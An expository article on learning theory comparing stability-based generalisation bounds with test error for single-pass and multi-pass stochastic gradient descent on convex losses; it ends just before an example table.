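# Algorithmic Stability and Test Error: Where They Diverge Across Training Passes, and the Finer Analyses Proposed

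## Test error, training error and what stability guarantees

Algorithmic stability measures how much a learning algorithm's output changes when one training example changes. Theorists use it to relate a model's error on its training data to its error on new data. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, trace the idea back at least to 1978, when Rogers and Wagner applied it to nearest-neighbour prediction. Arguments based on counting or measuring the set of possible predictors don't work for this method because the set is too rich.

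Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a standard method for training large models. It uses one training example at a time, moving the model's parameters a small step in a direction that lowers the loss on that example. It can make one or many passes through the data. For one broad family of problems, the known stability bounds for SGD have the same form regardless of the number of passes, yet the error on new data can go from optimal after the first pass to very bad after the second.

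### Four quantities and a small example

A learner receives a training set S of n examples z₁, …, zₙ, drawn independently from the same unknown distribution, and returns a model w from some allowed domain. A loss function f(w, z) measures how badly the model w does on an example z.

- The *population risk*, or test error, is the expected loss on a fresh example: F(w) = E f(w, z).
- The *empirical risk*, or training error, is the average loss on the training set: F_S(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(w, zᵢ).
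- The *excess risk* is F(w) − F(w⋆), where w⋆ is the model in the domain with the lowest test error.
- The *generalisation gap* is F(w) − F_S(w). It is positive when the model does better on the training data than on new data. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, subtract the other way round, so signs need some care when comparing papers.

Suppose each example is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the model is a single number w between 0 and 1, and the loss is the distance |w − z|. The test error is then 0.6(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.6 − 0.2w. It is lowest at w = 1, where it equals 0.4. With training sets of five examples, various outcomes are possible:

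| Training set | Model | Training error | Test error | Gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| four 1s, one 0 | w = 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0 |
| two 1s, three 0s | w = 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| two 1s, three 0s | w = 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| any | w = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

The models with the best and worst test error in the domain can both have a gap of +0.2. The model w = 0.5 has a loss of exactly 0.5 on every example, so its gap is zero on every training set, but its excess risk is at least 0.1.

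People use "generalises" to mean either that a model has a small gap between training and test error or that its test error is low. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reserve "generalizes" for a small gap and call a learner "consistent" if its excess risk goes to zero as n grows. A learner that ignores the data and always returns the same model generalises in their sense, but its test error may still be high.

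They also build a learner with the opposite profile. Examples are points between 0 and 1, a model is a finite set of such points, and the loss is 1 if the example is in the set and 0 otherwise. The learner returns its own training set, or the empty set if the training set contains a duplicate. Under any continuous distribution, the training error is 1 because the model contains every training example, and the test error is 0 because a fresh point almost surely falls outside the finite set. The gap is −1, the largest possible in magnitude, and the excess risk is zero. The example is contrived, but the learner is consistent under every distribution, including discrete ones.

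*The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the expected gap cannot be negative for a learner that exactly minimises training error. The minimiser's training error is no higher than that of w⋆, the expected training error of w⋆ is F(w⋆), and no model has test error below F(w⋆). SGD need not minimise training error, so its gap can take either sign.

### Stochastic convex optimisation and three kinds of SGD

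Most of the theory is about stochastic convex optimisation. The loss is convex in w, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It is also L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving w by some distance changes the loss by at most L times that distance. The domain is convex with diameter D. Two models can therefore differ by at most LD in their loss on the same example, so a bound of LD or more on the gap or the excess risk is *vacuous*, meaning that it rules nothing out.

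A loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes at a rate of at most β as w moves. The absolute loss in the example above is convex and 1-Lipschitz but not smooth, because its slope jumps from −1 to +1 at w = z. At such a kink, SGD uses a subgradient, the slope of a line that touches the graph there and stays on or below it.

A convex loss makes training error easy to minimise, but in high dimension the minimiser can still have high test error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example in which the model is a vector w of length at most 1 in d dimensions. Each example switches every coordinate on or off by a fair coin flip, and the loss is the length of the part of w that lies on the switched-on coordinates. The best model is w = 0, which has zero loss. With n training examples and d greater than 2ⁿ, the probability is above 0.63 that at least one coordinate is off in all of them. The unit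 vector along that coordinate then has training error 0 and test error 1/2. In an infinite-dimensional version, adding a small term to the loss makes the minimiser of training error unique, but its test error is still at least 1/2 when the best available is at most 0.01.

This rules out *uniform convergence*, the traditional strategy of proving that training and test error are close for all models in the domain at once. Some models have a large gap, so a useful guarantee has to depend on which model the algorithm picks, and stability is one way to get such a guarantee.

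SGD starts at w₀ = 0 and repeats the update

w_{t+1} = Π(w_t − η g_t),

where η is the step size, g_t is a subgradient of the loss on the current example, and Π moves the result back to the nearest point of the domain if it has left. In the small example, each step simply moves w by η towards the observed value, stopping at 0 or 1. The output is usually an average of the models visited along the way. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, distinguish three versions by how they choose the next example:

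- *One-pass SGD* uses each example exactly once, so the number of steps T equals n.
- *Multi-pass SGD* makes K passes, or epochs, over the whole training set, so T = nK. It may keep one shuffled order throughout or reshuffle before each pass.
- *With-replacement SGD* picks an example at random from the training set at every step, so some examples come up twice before others appear at all.

The choice matters because the current model depends on the examples already used to train it. In one-pass SGD, the model w_t depends only on earlier examples, so the next one is effectively a fresh draw from the distribution, and the step follows, on average, a subgradient of the test error itself. An *online-to-batch* argument uses this to bound test error directly. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a full proof of this kind and points out that SGD can find a low-risk model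 without computing the empirical risk.

From the second pass on, the model has already been trained on the next example, so the argument fails. With-replacement SGD draws examples independently throughout, but it draws them from the training set, so on average it descends the training error. Hardt and colleagues call the restriction to single passes an important limitation of the earlier theory, and they turned to stability to avoid it.

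### Three ways to measure stability

The standard definition comes from Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*. In their version an algorithm has uniform stability β if, for every training set, every choice of one example to delete and every test point, the deletion changes the loss at that point by at most β. Replacing an example amounts to a deletion and an insertion, so it changes the loss by at most 2β. Later work mostly defines stability through replacement from the start. Hardt and colleagues also allow for algorithms that make random choices, as SGD does when it shuffles the data. In that form the *uniform stability* of an algorithm A is

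ε_stab = sup E_A ( f(A(S), z) − f(A(S′), z) ),

where the supremum runs over all test points z and all pairs of training sets S and S′ that differ in one example, and the expectation E_A averages over the algorithm's own random choices.

The data distribution does not appear in this formula, so a training set that would almost never occur counts as much as a typical one. This can make the measure very pessimistic. In the small example, the learner that minimises training error returns 1 if most of the examples are 1s and 0 if most are 0s. With three 1s and two 0s, changing a single 1 to a 0 flips the answer, and the loss on any test point changes by 1. The uniform stability is therefore 1, the full range of the loss. It is still 1 with 1,001 examples, because a training set with a majority of one is still possible. Bousquet and Elisseeff noticed the same problem for classifiers scored as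 right or wrong, where uniform stability can only be 0 or 1, and is 0 only if the algorithm always returns the same function.

*Argument stability* replaces the change in loss with the distance between the two learned parameter vectors. In *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) use the worst-case version, the supremum of E‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ over neighbouring training sets. Because the loss is L-Lipschitz, uniform stability is at most L times this distance. This is convenient for SGD because one can analyse the runs on S and S′ side by side and track the distance between their parameters.

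The converse does not hold. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that two parameter vectors can be far apart and still give almost identical predictions. Argument stability also has an average version, which uses the expected distance over random training sets instead of the largest distance.

*On-average stability* drops the worst case for the loss as well. Draw a second sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ from the same distribution, independent of the first, and write S⁽ⁱ⁾ for the training set S with zᵢ replaced by z′ᵢ. The replace-one form of on-average stability is

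Δ = E (1/n) Σᵢ ( f(A(S), z′ᵢ) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′ᵢ) ).

Each term evaluates two models on the same point z′ᵢ, the first trained without that point and the second trained with it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the absolute value of the whole expression, while Zhao keeps the sign, which is more useful when the gap may be negative.

### Swapping one example

The link between stability and the gap needs only a few lines. The point z′ᵢ is independent of S, so it can serve as a fresh test example for A(S), and averaging over i gives

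E F(A(S)) = E (1/n) Σᵢ f(A(S), z′ᵢ).

Now consider the training error, which is the average of f(A(S), zᵢ). Both zᵢ and z′ᵢ are independent draws from one distribution, so exchanging their names changes no expectation. The exchange turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾ and zᵢ into z′ᵢ, and therefore

E F_S(A(S)) = E (1/n) Σᵢ f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′ᵢ).

Subtract the second line from the first. The left side is the expected generalisation gap and the right side is Δ. The two are equal, for any algorithm and any distribution. Moreover, S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ differ in one example, so no term in the sum can exceed ε_stab in absolute value once one averages over the algorithm's randomness. Hence

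| E ( F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S)) ) | = |Δ| ≤ ε_stab.

Bousquet and Elisseeff proved an early version of the identity for algorithms that ignore the order of their examples. SGD depends on that order, since the first and last examples in a single pass affect the result differently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remove the restriction by averaging over the position i.

The majority rule from the small example allows a check by hand. With five examples, a replacement changes the model only if the other four split two against two (probability 0.3456) and the old and new examples differ (probability 0.48). In that case the original model has loss 1 on the new example and the retrained one has loss 0, so Δ = 0.3456 × 0.48 ≈ 0.166. Direct computation gives an expected test error of about 0.463 and an expected training error of about 0.298, and their difference matches Δ up to rounding. The uniform stability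 of 1 is about six times the expected gap, and the discrepancy widens with more data because near-ties become rare and the expected gap shrinks towards zero.

One caveat is that all of this concerns an average over training sets, in which positive gaps on some sets can cancel negative gaps on others. Guarantees for the particular training set at hand are harder to get. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, review the history. The original argument of Bousquet and Elisseeff inflates the stability term by a factor of order √n, so an algorithm with uniform stability around 1/√n has a vanishing gap in expectation and a useless bound with high probability. Later work reduced the factor to log n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen remove that too: for a deterministic algorithm with losses between 0 and M, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

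ε_stab log(1/δ) + M √(log(1/δ)/n).

They also show that no bound based on uniform stability alone can improve on this order in the worst case. So any trouble stability has with test error does not come from moving from an average over training sets to a single training set.

### From a small gap to low test error

A bound on the gap becomes a bound on test error through a simple inequality. For a learned model ŵ,

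F(ŵ) ≤ F_S(ŵ) + |F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ)|.

Training error is something one can measure, and stability controls the expected gap. Proofs about excess risk use a slightly longer version. Write w_S for the model with the lowest training error and split the excess risk into three parts:

F(ŵ) − F(w⋆) = ( F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ) ) + ( F_S(ŵ) − F_S(w_S) ) + ( F_S(w_S) − F(w⋆) ).

The first part is the gap. The second is the *optimisation error*, the amount by which the algorithm's training error exceeds the minimum. The third is at most zero in expectation, because w_S fits the training set at least as well as w⋆ does. Expected excess risk is therefore at most ε_stab plus the expected optimisation error. For the majority rule with five examples, the three parts are 0.1659, 0 and −0.1024, which sum to an excess risk of 0.0635.

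Reducing one term in the bound tends to increase the other. The constant model w = 0.5 is perfectly stable but does not fit the data. A more useful compromise is to add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training error before minimising it. The penalty adds curvature to the objective, which keeps the minimiser from moving far when one example changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if each example's loss has curvature of at least λ, the minimiser has uniform stability of at most 4L²/(λn). A larger λ improves stability but worsens the fit. With λ of order 1/√n, the excess risk is also of order 1/√n, even on problems where uniform convergence fails, such as the one with the switched-off coordinates.

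However, the inequality gives only an upper bound on test error. In the third row of the table, the training error is 0.6 and the gap is −0.2, so the bound is 0.8, while the true test error is 0.4. A negative gap means that test error is lower than training error, but its absolute value still raises the bound. For the learner that memorises its training set, the bound is 2 and the test error is 0. A large gap, and hence poor stability, is not by itself evidence that test error is high.

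Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that on any learnable problem, a class that includes stochastic convex optimisation, any two of these properties of a learner imply the third as n grows: its training error approaches the minimum, its test error approaches the minimum, and the gap between the two errors approaches zero. So a learner with low test error and a persistently large gap must have training error well above the minimum. One-pass SGD is such a learner on some nonsmooth problems.

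### The puzzle across passes

Bassily and colleagues established upper and lower bounds, matching up to constants, on the argument stability of SGD for nonsmooth convex losses. For a given version of the algorithm, a single expression in η, T and n covers any number of passes. With a step size of order 1/√n, the standard choice for one pass, the bound is already vacuous at the end of that pass, and in high dimension no better stability bound is possible. But classical theory guarantees that the algorithm's excess risk at that point is of order 1/√n, which is optimal. Vansover-Hager and colleagues proved that one more pass can raise the excess risk to a level that does not shrink with n.

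In their discussion of earlier work, they note that the stability bounds "apply uniformly across epochs", and so explain neither why SGD does well in its first pass nor why overfitting begins only with the second. They conclude that instability and generalisation behaviour are mismatched, and call for an analysis that goes beyond plain stability. "Generalisation" here must mean low test error. If it meant a small gap between test and training error, there would be much less to explain, since on-average stability equals the expected gap in every pass.

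The word "uniform" also has two meanings here. In "uniform stability" it refers to the worst case over training sets, replaced examples and test points. In the complaint about epochs it means that the same formula applies to every pass. A remedy for one kind of uniformity need not help with the other. One could keep the worst case over training sets and derive a separate bound for the first pass, or average over training sets and still use the same formula for every pass.

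Fixing both would not be enough either. Computing the on-average stability of SGD exactly for each pass would, by the identity above, give the exact expected gap. But where one-pass SGD has a large gap, adding its absolute value to the training error would still give a poor bound on test error. Vansover-Hager and colleagues therefore use different arguments for the two passes. The online-to-batch proof accounts for the first pass but fails as soon as examples repeat, while stability bounds are uninformative during the first pass and become tight after the second.

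## Smooth convex losses: a stability bound that grows steadily with training

The mismatch between stability and test error across passes concerns losses with kinks. For smooth losses, Hardt and colleagues had already proved a stability bound that starts at zero and rises by the same small amount in every pass. If each loss is convex, L-Lipschitz and β-smooth, and the step size η is at most 2/β, then after T steps SGD satisfies

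ε_stab ≤ 2L²ηT/n.

### Two runs side by side

The analysis tracks the distance between two models trained with SGD on neighbouring training sets S and S′. Both runs start from the same point and pick the same positions in the same order.

At most steps, both runs use the same example z, so both apply the same map G(w) = w − η∇f(w, z). Could G push two models v and w apart? Expanding the square gives

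‖G(v) − G(w)‖² = ‖v − w‖² − 2η⟨∇f(v) − ∇f(w), v − w⟩ + η²‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖².

The last term increases the distance and the middle one reduces it. Convexity and smoothness together guarantee that the middle term is large enough, through a property called co-coercivity:

⟨∇f(v) − ∇f(w), v − w⟩ ≥ (1/β)‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖².

Substituting this in gives

‖G(v) − G(w)‖² ≤ ‖v − w‖² − η(2/β − η)‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖².

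For η up to 2/β, the subtracted quantity is never negative, so the two models cannot move apart. The limit can't be higher because, under the loss (β/2)w², a step multiplies the distance between any two models by |1 − ηβ|, which exceeds 1 when η exceeds 2/β. If the loss has a kink, two models can move apart at any step size. Under the absolute loss |w − z|, for example, two models just on either side of z step past each other and end up almost 2η apart.

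Projecting the models back onto a convex domain never increases the distance between them either, so they can move farther apart only at a step that uses the replaced example. At such a step, the two runs follow different gradients, each of length at most L, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL.

With-replacement SGD draws the replaced example with probability 1/n at each step, so the expected distance grows by at most 2ηL/n per step. Multi-pass SGD uses that example exactly once per pass, so after K passes the distance is at most 2ηLK, which again equals 2ηLT/n. Multiplying the distance bound by L bounds the difference in loss, which completes the proof. The proof doesn't depend on whether an example has been used before, so it also holds for later passes.

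### From the stability bound to test error

Suppose n = 10,000, L = 1 and η = 1/√n = 0.01. The theorem then covers losses with β up to 200. The bound is 0.02K after K passes, with no jump at the end of the first pass. If the domain is the unit ball, so that D = 2, the bound becomes vacuous only at 100 passes. For nonsmooth losses, the corresponding bound has an extra term of order η√T, which is already 1 after one pass with these numbers.

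Hardt and colleagues also show that averaging the models along the way roughly halves the stability bound. They add this to a standard bound on optimisation error. Writing R for the distance from the starting point to the minimiser of training error, the expected excess risk of the averaged model is at most

R²/(2ηT) + L²η/2 + L²ηT/n.

The first two terms bound the optimisation error, and the third is the stability term. In the unit ball, with SGD starting at the centre, R is at most 1. The table gives the bounds for the example, first with η fixed at 0.01 and then with the η that minimises the excess risk bound for each number of passes.

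| Passes | Stability of last model, η = 0.01 | Excess risk, η = 0.01 | Excess risk, best η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.0173 (η ≈ 0.0058) |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.028 | 0.0158 (η ≈ 0.0032) |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.106 | 0.0145 (η ≈ 0.0007) |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.505 | 0.0142 (η ≈ 0.00014) |

For one pass with η = 0.01, the online-to-batch argument gives 0.01 and the stability bound is 0.020, so the two agree to within a factor of two on smooth losses. A second pass at the same step size can't do much harm, since it raises the stability bound only to 0.028. If the step size shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K, SGD can make any number of passes and keep its excess risk at order 1/√n. However, the table doesn't show that extra passes help, because even its best entry is about 1.4 times the one-pass guarantee.

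This optimisation bound assumes independent draws from the training set, as in with-replacement SGD. The stability argument also covers shuffled passes, but the training error of shuffled SGD needs its own analysis. Vansover-Hager and colleagues credit Nagaraj and colleagues (2019) with upper bounds for smooth functions.

The growth with T also disappears if every example's loss has curvature of at least γ. For η up to 1/β, each shared step then shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − ηγ, so the contributions from the replaced example form a geometric series. The stability bound becomes 2L²/(γn) for any number of steps. With γ = 0.01 in the example, this is 0.02, the same as the general bound after one pass.

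### How much of the bound is real

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, show that the growth in the upper bound on uniform stability is not just the result of a loose proof. They construct smooth convex losses and two neighbouring training sets for which the stability of SGD is at least LηT/(2n), a quarter of the upper bound when L = 1. The losses are quadratics, modified far from the origin to keep their gradients bounded. The replaced example pushes the two runs apart in a direction that is orthogonal to all the other examples and has almost no curvature, so nothing brings the runs back together.

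That result concerns the worst pair of training sets, whereas *Select without Fear* (Nikolakakis, Karbasi and Kalogerias, 2023) bounds the expected generalisation gap itself. For smooth convex losses without projection, the largest possible gap lies between L²ηT/(2n) and 2L²ηT/n. This holds for any method of choosing batches that doesn't depend on the data, including shuffled passes, a fixed order and full-batch gradient descent. The upper bound averages over which example is replaced. A step on a single example is affected by only one of the n possible replacements, whatever the order, so the average contribution per step is always 2ηL/n.

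Averaging matters more when the step size varies. Suppose SGD visits the examples in a fixed order, and the step size restarts each pass, running η₁, η₁/2, η₁/3 and so on. Uniform stability must cover the case where the replaced example comes first, when the step is largest. With n = 10,000, the resulting value can be about 1,000 times the bound Nikolakakis and colleagues give for the expected gap.

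They make this point with a linear loss. For a one-dimensional version with a constant step size η, let f(w, z) = wz, where z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. After K passes without projection, the model is −ηK Σ zᵢ. Replacing a +1 by a −1 moves it by 2ηK, so uniform stability is 2ηK, which equals the upper bound. The expected gap is half that, ηK. But every model has a test error of 0, because z averages to zero, so the excess risk is 0 after any number of passes. The "optimal" generalisation that Nikolakakis and colleagues prove therefore refers only to the gap.

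A lower bound on excess risk needs a different example. Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, add a little curvature to the linear loss:

f(w, z) = w²/(2ηT) + zw.

The test error is now w²/(2ηT), which is lowest at w = 0. A training set of n coin flips is typically out of balance by about √n, so each step pushes w in the same direction by about η/√n on average. The curvature is too weak to cancel this drift within T steps. The model therefore ends up on the order of ηT/√n from the optimum, with excess risk of order ηT/n. Together with an optimisation term, this gives a lower bound of order 1/(ηT) + ηT/n for both with-replacement SGD and full-batch gradient descent. This bound matches the upper bound in its dependence on ηT and n, and seems to establish that long training causes overfitting even on smooth losses.

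### The bounded-domain objection

Burla and Livni (2026) disagree in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. They point out that these lower bounds apply to gradient methods without projection, and that overfitting in the examples begins only when the model's norm reaches order √n. The losses may then become arbitrarily large, "in which case there is no hope for learnability". In their view, the example shows that learning on an unbounded domain is ill-posed, and we can learn little from it about the algorithm. Vansover-Hager and colleagues make the same objection, noting that with an unbounded range of losses it is intractable to estimate the test error of even a single fixed model.

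In the running example, if the training set is out of balance by √n = 100 and there is no projection, the final model is on average about 0.63K from the optimum after K passes, and its excess risk is about 0.002K. The excess risk reaches 1 after 500 passes, when the model is more than 300 away from the optimum at 0.

If we restrict w to the interval from −1 to 1, no model has excess risk above 1/(2ηT), which is 0.005/K, or 0.0025 after two passes and 0.0005 after ten. The loss in this example gets flatter as T grows, so w has to move further to raise the risk by the same amount. Long training on this problem is therefore harmless when the domain is bounded.

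On a bounded interval, training and test error differ by at most order LD/√n for all models at once, so fitting the training set more closely cannot raise excess risk above that order. No other one-dimensional example could therefore establish this lower bound on risk, and the objection to it holds. Long training may still be unsafe for some smooth losses on bounded domains, but a counterexample would need many dimensions.

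The objection is much weaker against lower bounds on stability. With the plain linear loss on the same interval and a training set of 5,000 +1s and 5,000 −1s in alternating order, the model returns to 0 after every pass. Changing one +1 to a −1 makes the model end each pass 0.02 further from 0, so it reaches the edge of the interval after 50 passes. Uniform stability is then 1, as the upper bound allows, and no loss exceeds 1 in size. But for random training sets, the expected gap on this interval cannot exceed about 0.008, and the excess risk is still 0. So even for smooth losses on a bounded domain, uniform stability can be more than 100 times the expected gap if training is long enough.

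### Long training when one model fits every example

A problem is *realisable* if a single model w⋆ minimises the loss on every example, as in linear regression without noise. The known upper bound on the excess risk of SGD is then smaller, of order 1/(ηT) + η/n + ηT/n², because gradients shrink as the losses do. The last term still makes the bound grow eventually. Zhang, Teng and Zhang prove a lower bound with the same term for ηT up to order n, which is 100 passes in the running example. In that range the term is at most of order 1/n, so it adds little overfitting.

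Beyond that point the upper bound keeps rising, while their lower bound is only of order 1/(ηT) + 1/n. After 10,000 passes in the running example, the upper bound is of order 0.01 and the lower bound of order 0.0001. Zhang, Teng and Zhang conjecture that the lower bound gives the correct order and that excess risk stays at order 1/n however long training lasts. The abstract of their AISTATS 2025 version, *Generalization Lower Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, is inconsistent about this regime, but the theorems leave the question open.

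Two special cases support the conjecture. In one dimension, every small enough step moves the model towards w⋆ without passing it, so test error cannot rise. In noiseless linear regression with bounded inputs, a separate argument gives a rate of order 1/n up to logarithmic factors. The one-dimensional proof doesn't extend to higher dimensions because a model can get closer to w⋆ and still have higher test error, if its remaining error lies in a direction that raises the loss more.

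Unbounded domains are not a concern here. If w⋆ is in the interior of the domain, the loss gradient at w⋆ is zero on every example, so SGD started there would never move. Since a step cannot increase the distance between two models, SGD started anywhere else never gets further from w⋆ than its starting point.

### Several passes on a bounded domain

For smooth losses that are not realisable, the upper bound of Hardt and colleagues holds on bounded domains and rules out a collapse in the second pass at the usual step size. A matching lower bound is missing. After 50 passes with η = 0.01, the upper bound on excess risk is about 0.5, while the one-dimensional example has excess risk of order 0.01 at most. In 2025, Vansover-Hager and colleagues listed the multi-pass risk of smooth losses as an open question and expected it to need significantly different techniques from their own.

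Burla and Livni have since proved a lower bound of order √(ηT/n^1.5) for full-batch gradient descent with projection once ηT exceeds √n, so very long training does overfit on some bounded problems. But their losses have kinks, and they say the result doesn't apply to smooth objectives.

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) reports that the known failures of multi-pass SGD and full-batch gradient descent all involve nonsmooth losses. But it also constructs smooth, realisable problems in which some minimisers of training error have test error that doesn't shrink with n, while others do well. A proof that long training is safe for smooth losses would therefore have to show that SGD avoids the bad minimisers.

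## The first pass over nonsmooth losses: low test error without stability

The first step of the argument behind the smooth stability bound fails for losses with kinks, because two runs of SGD can move apart even when both use the same example. At the step size that gives one-pass SGD its optimal test error, the stability bound for these losses is vacuous by the end of the pass.

### How a kink separates two models

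In one dimension, convexity limits how far a shared step can separate two models. The step moves them towards each other by at most 2ηL. They may overshoot, but their new distance can't exceed the larger of the old distance and 2ηL. For example, two models on either side of the kink in |w − z| can end up almost 2η apart after a shared step, but the next shared step brings them back across the kink.

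In many dimensions, each overshoot can go in a new direction. An example is the loss f(w) = max(0, w₁, …, w_d), which is the largest coordinate of w, or zero if no coordinate is positive. A model at the origin is at a minimum, and SGD may stay there because 0 is a valid subgradient. Suppose a second model starts with every coordinate equal to the same tiny positive number. All coordinates tie for the largest, so SGD picks one, say the first, and lowers it by η. The first coordinate is now negative and the others still tie, so the next step lowers the second coordinate, and so on. After T steps, T coordinates are close to −η and the model is about η√T from the origin. With η = 0.01 and T = 10,000, two models that started almost together end up 1 apart, half the diameter of the unit ball.

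*Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent* (2021) uses this example for gradient descent and shows it is close to the worst case. For any convex L-Lipschitz loss, the final distance is at most the initial distance plus 2Lη√T.

According to *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026), rounding the parameters to a fixed grid after each step can cause a similar separation in two or more dimensions, even if the loss is smooth and convex.

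### The stability rate

Bassily and colleagues turn this picture into bounds for SGD on neighbouring training sets. As in the smooth case, a shared step changes the squared distance between two models v and w by at most −2η⟨g_v − g_w, v − w⟩ + η²‖g_v − g_w‖², where g_v and g_w are subgradients of the same loss. Without smoothness, convexity guarantees only that the inner product is not negative. It may be zero, and then nothing offsets the squared term, which can be as large as 4η²L². The *squared* distance therefore grows by at most 4η²L² per shared step, which adds up to a distance of 2Lη√T after T steps. A step on the replaced example can still add 2ηL to the distance itself, as in the smooth case. For SGD that repeats a fixed order, the two effects combine to give

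‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ ≤ 2Lη√T + 4LηT/n,

and uniform stability is at most L times this.

The matching lower bound uses two kinds of example. An ordinary example has the loss max(0, w₁ − ν, …, w_D − ν), where ν is a tiny threshold. A special example has an almost flat linear loss, and one step on it raises all D coordinates by slightly more than ν. The training set S′ contains only ordinary examples, so SGD stays at the origin. In S, one example is special. SGD stays at the origin until it reaches that example, and after that each ordinary example lowers a new coordinate by η. If the special example comes first, the two runs end up about η√T apart. If its position is random, their expected distance at the end of the first pass is about two thirds of that. The construction needs D = min(T, 1/η²) dimensions, which is 10,000 in the running example.

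Bassily and colleagues point out that the lower bound only works if SGD starts exactly where the kinks meet, and that a random starting point would keep it away from the kinks. They leave open whether a similar lower bound holds for random starts.

A second reason for caution is that the two models, though far apart, have almost the same loss on both kinds of example. To turn the distance into a difference in loss, one can add a third kind of example whose loss is the length of w and leave it out of both training sets. Uniform stability has to cover this example even if it never occurs under the data distribution. The lower bound therefore shows that SGD can be unstable in the worst case, but not that the gap between training and test error is ever large.

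In the running example, n = 10,000 and η = 0.01. Without constants, η√T is 1 after one pass and 1.41 after two, while ηT/n is only 0.01 and 0.02. With constants, the bound is 2.04 after one pass and 2.91 after two. Two models in the unit ball are at most 2 apart, so both values are vacuous. The bound also doesn't indicate any special change between the first pass and the second.

A smaller step size can make the stability bound useful again, but training then takes much longer. For an excess risk of order 1/√n, the optimisation error requires ηT to be at least of order √n, and stability requires η√T to be at most of order 1/√n. Dividing the first condition by the second gives √T of at least order n, so the stability proof requires about n² steps, or n passes. In the running example, it requires 10,000 passes with a step size of 0.000001, although SGD achieves the same order of excess risk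 in one pass with η = 0.01.

### The proof that needs new examples

The guarantee for one pass comes from the online-to-batch argument. Koren, in *Beyond Online-to-Batch*, a talk on the generalisation of SGD, sets out the standard proof in a few lines. Let R be the distance from the starting point to the best model w⋆. Expanding the square for a single step gives

‖w_{t+1} − w⋆‖² ≤ ‖w_t − w⋆‖² − 2η⟨g_t, w_t − w⋆⟩ + η²L².

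Rearrange this and average over the n steps of the pass. Most of the distances cancel, leaving

(1/n) Σ_t ⟨g_t, w_t − w⋆⟩ ≤ R²/(2ηn) + ηL²/2.

So far this is only algebra. It holds for any examples in any order, including repeated ones.

The next step is the one that needs every example to be new. The model w_t depends only on earlier examples, and the current example is independent of those. Given w_t, the expected value of g_t is therefore a subgradient of the test error F at w_t, and convexity gives

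E⟨g_t, w_t − w⋆⟩ ≥ E F(w_t) − F(w⋆).

If SGD had already used the current example, w_t would depend on it and the inequality could fail. The average model ŵ has a test error no higher than the average test error of the models visited, again by convexity, so

E F(ŵ) − F(w⋆) ≤ R²/(2ηn) + ηL²/2.

With η = R/(L√n), the right side is LR/√n, which is 0.01 in the running example. Since R is at most D, this is at most LD/√n, and Nemirovsky and Yudin showed in 1983 that no method can improve on that order in the worst case.

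*Lectures on optimization* (2026) notes that treating SGD as a method for directly minimising test error limits training to n steps. On a second pass, the algebraic part of the proof would give a slightly smaller number, 0.0075 instead of 0.01, but that number would no longer bound the test error.

The proof doesn't use the dimension, the smoothness of the loss or the training error. It is closely related to the loss on each example on arrival, just before SGD uses it. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) shows that for losses between 0 and 1, the average test error of the models visited exceeds the average loss on arrival by at most √(2 ln(2/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.027. Training error is measured on all the examples using the final model. Later steps can raise the loss on earlier examples, so a low loss on arrival doesn't guarantee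 a low training error.

### Benign underfitting

*Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2023) constructs a convex, Lipschitz problem on which one-pass SGD with a step size of order 1/√n has excess risk of order 1/√n, while its expected training error exceeds the minimum by an amount that doesn't shrink as n grows. The gap between training and test error is also of constant size. The paper calls this *benign underfitting* because the model fits the training data badly but does well on new data.

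Their loss includes the penalty from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' counterexample to uniform convergence. The penalty is the length of the part of w on the switched-on coordinates. Each coordinate is on with probability 1/(4n²), rather than 1/2 as in the counterexample, so the penalty adds at most 1/(2n) to the test error of any model in the unit ball.

In the training set, however, some coordinates are on far more often than expected from their probability. With enough dimensions, it is likely that for every step t there is a coordinate i_t that is on in all the examples before t and off in example t and all later ones. If SGD lowers coordinate i_t by η at step t, the loss rises on every example SGD has already used. This coordinate is off in the later examples, so their penalty gives no gradient to undo the change.

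For SGD to take these steps, the loss has to identify the right coordinate. Koren and colleagues give every coordinate a second parameter that counts the past examples in which the coordinate was on. A small linear term in the loss raises this counter slightly with each such example. Another term is the maximum, over all coordinates, of the coordinate plus its counter. This maximum is attained at an unused coordinate that has been on in every example so far, and its subgradient lowers only that coordinate. If several coordinates tie, SGD takes the first. This choice depends only on past examples, so the coordinate is very likely to be off in all later ones.

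With four examples, the pattern looks like this (1 means on, 0 means off):

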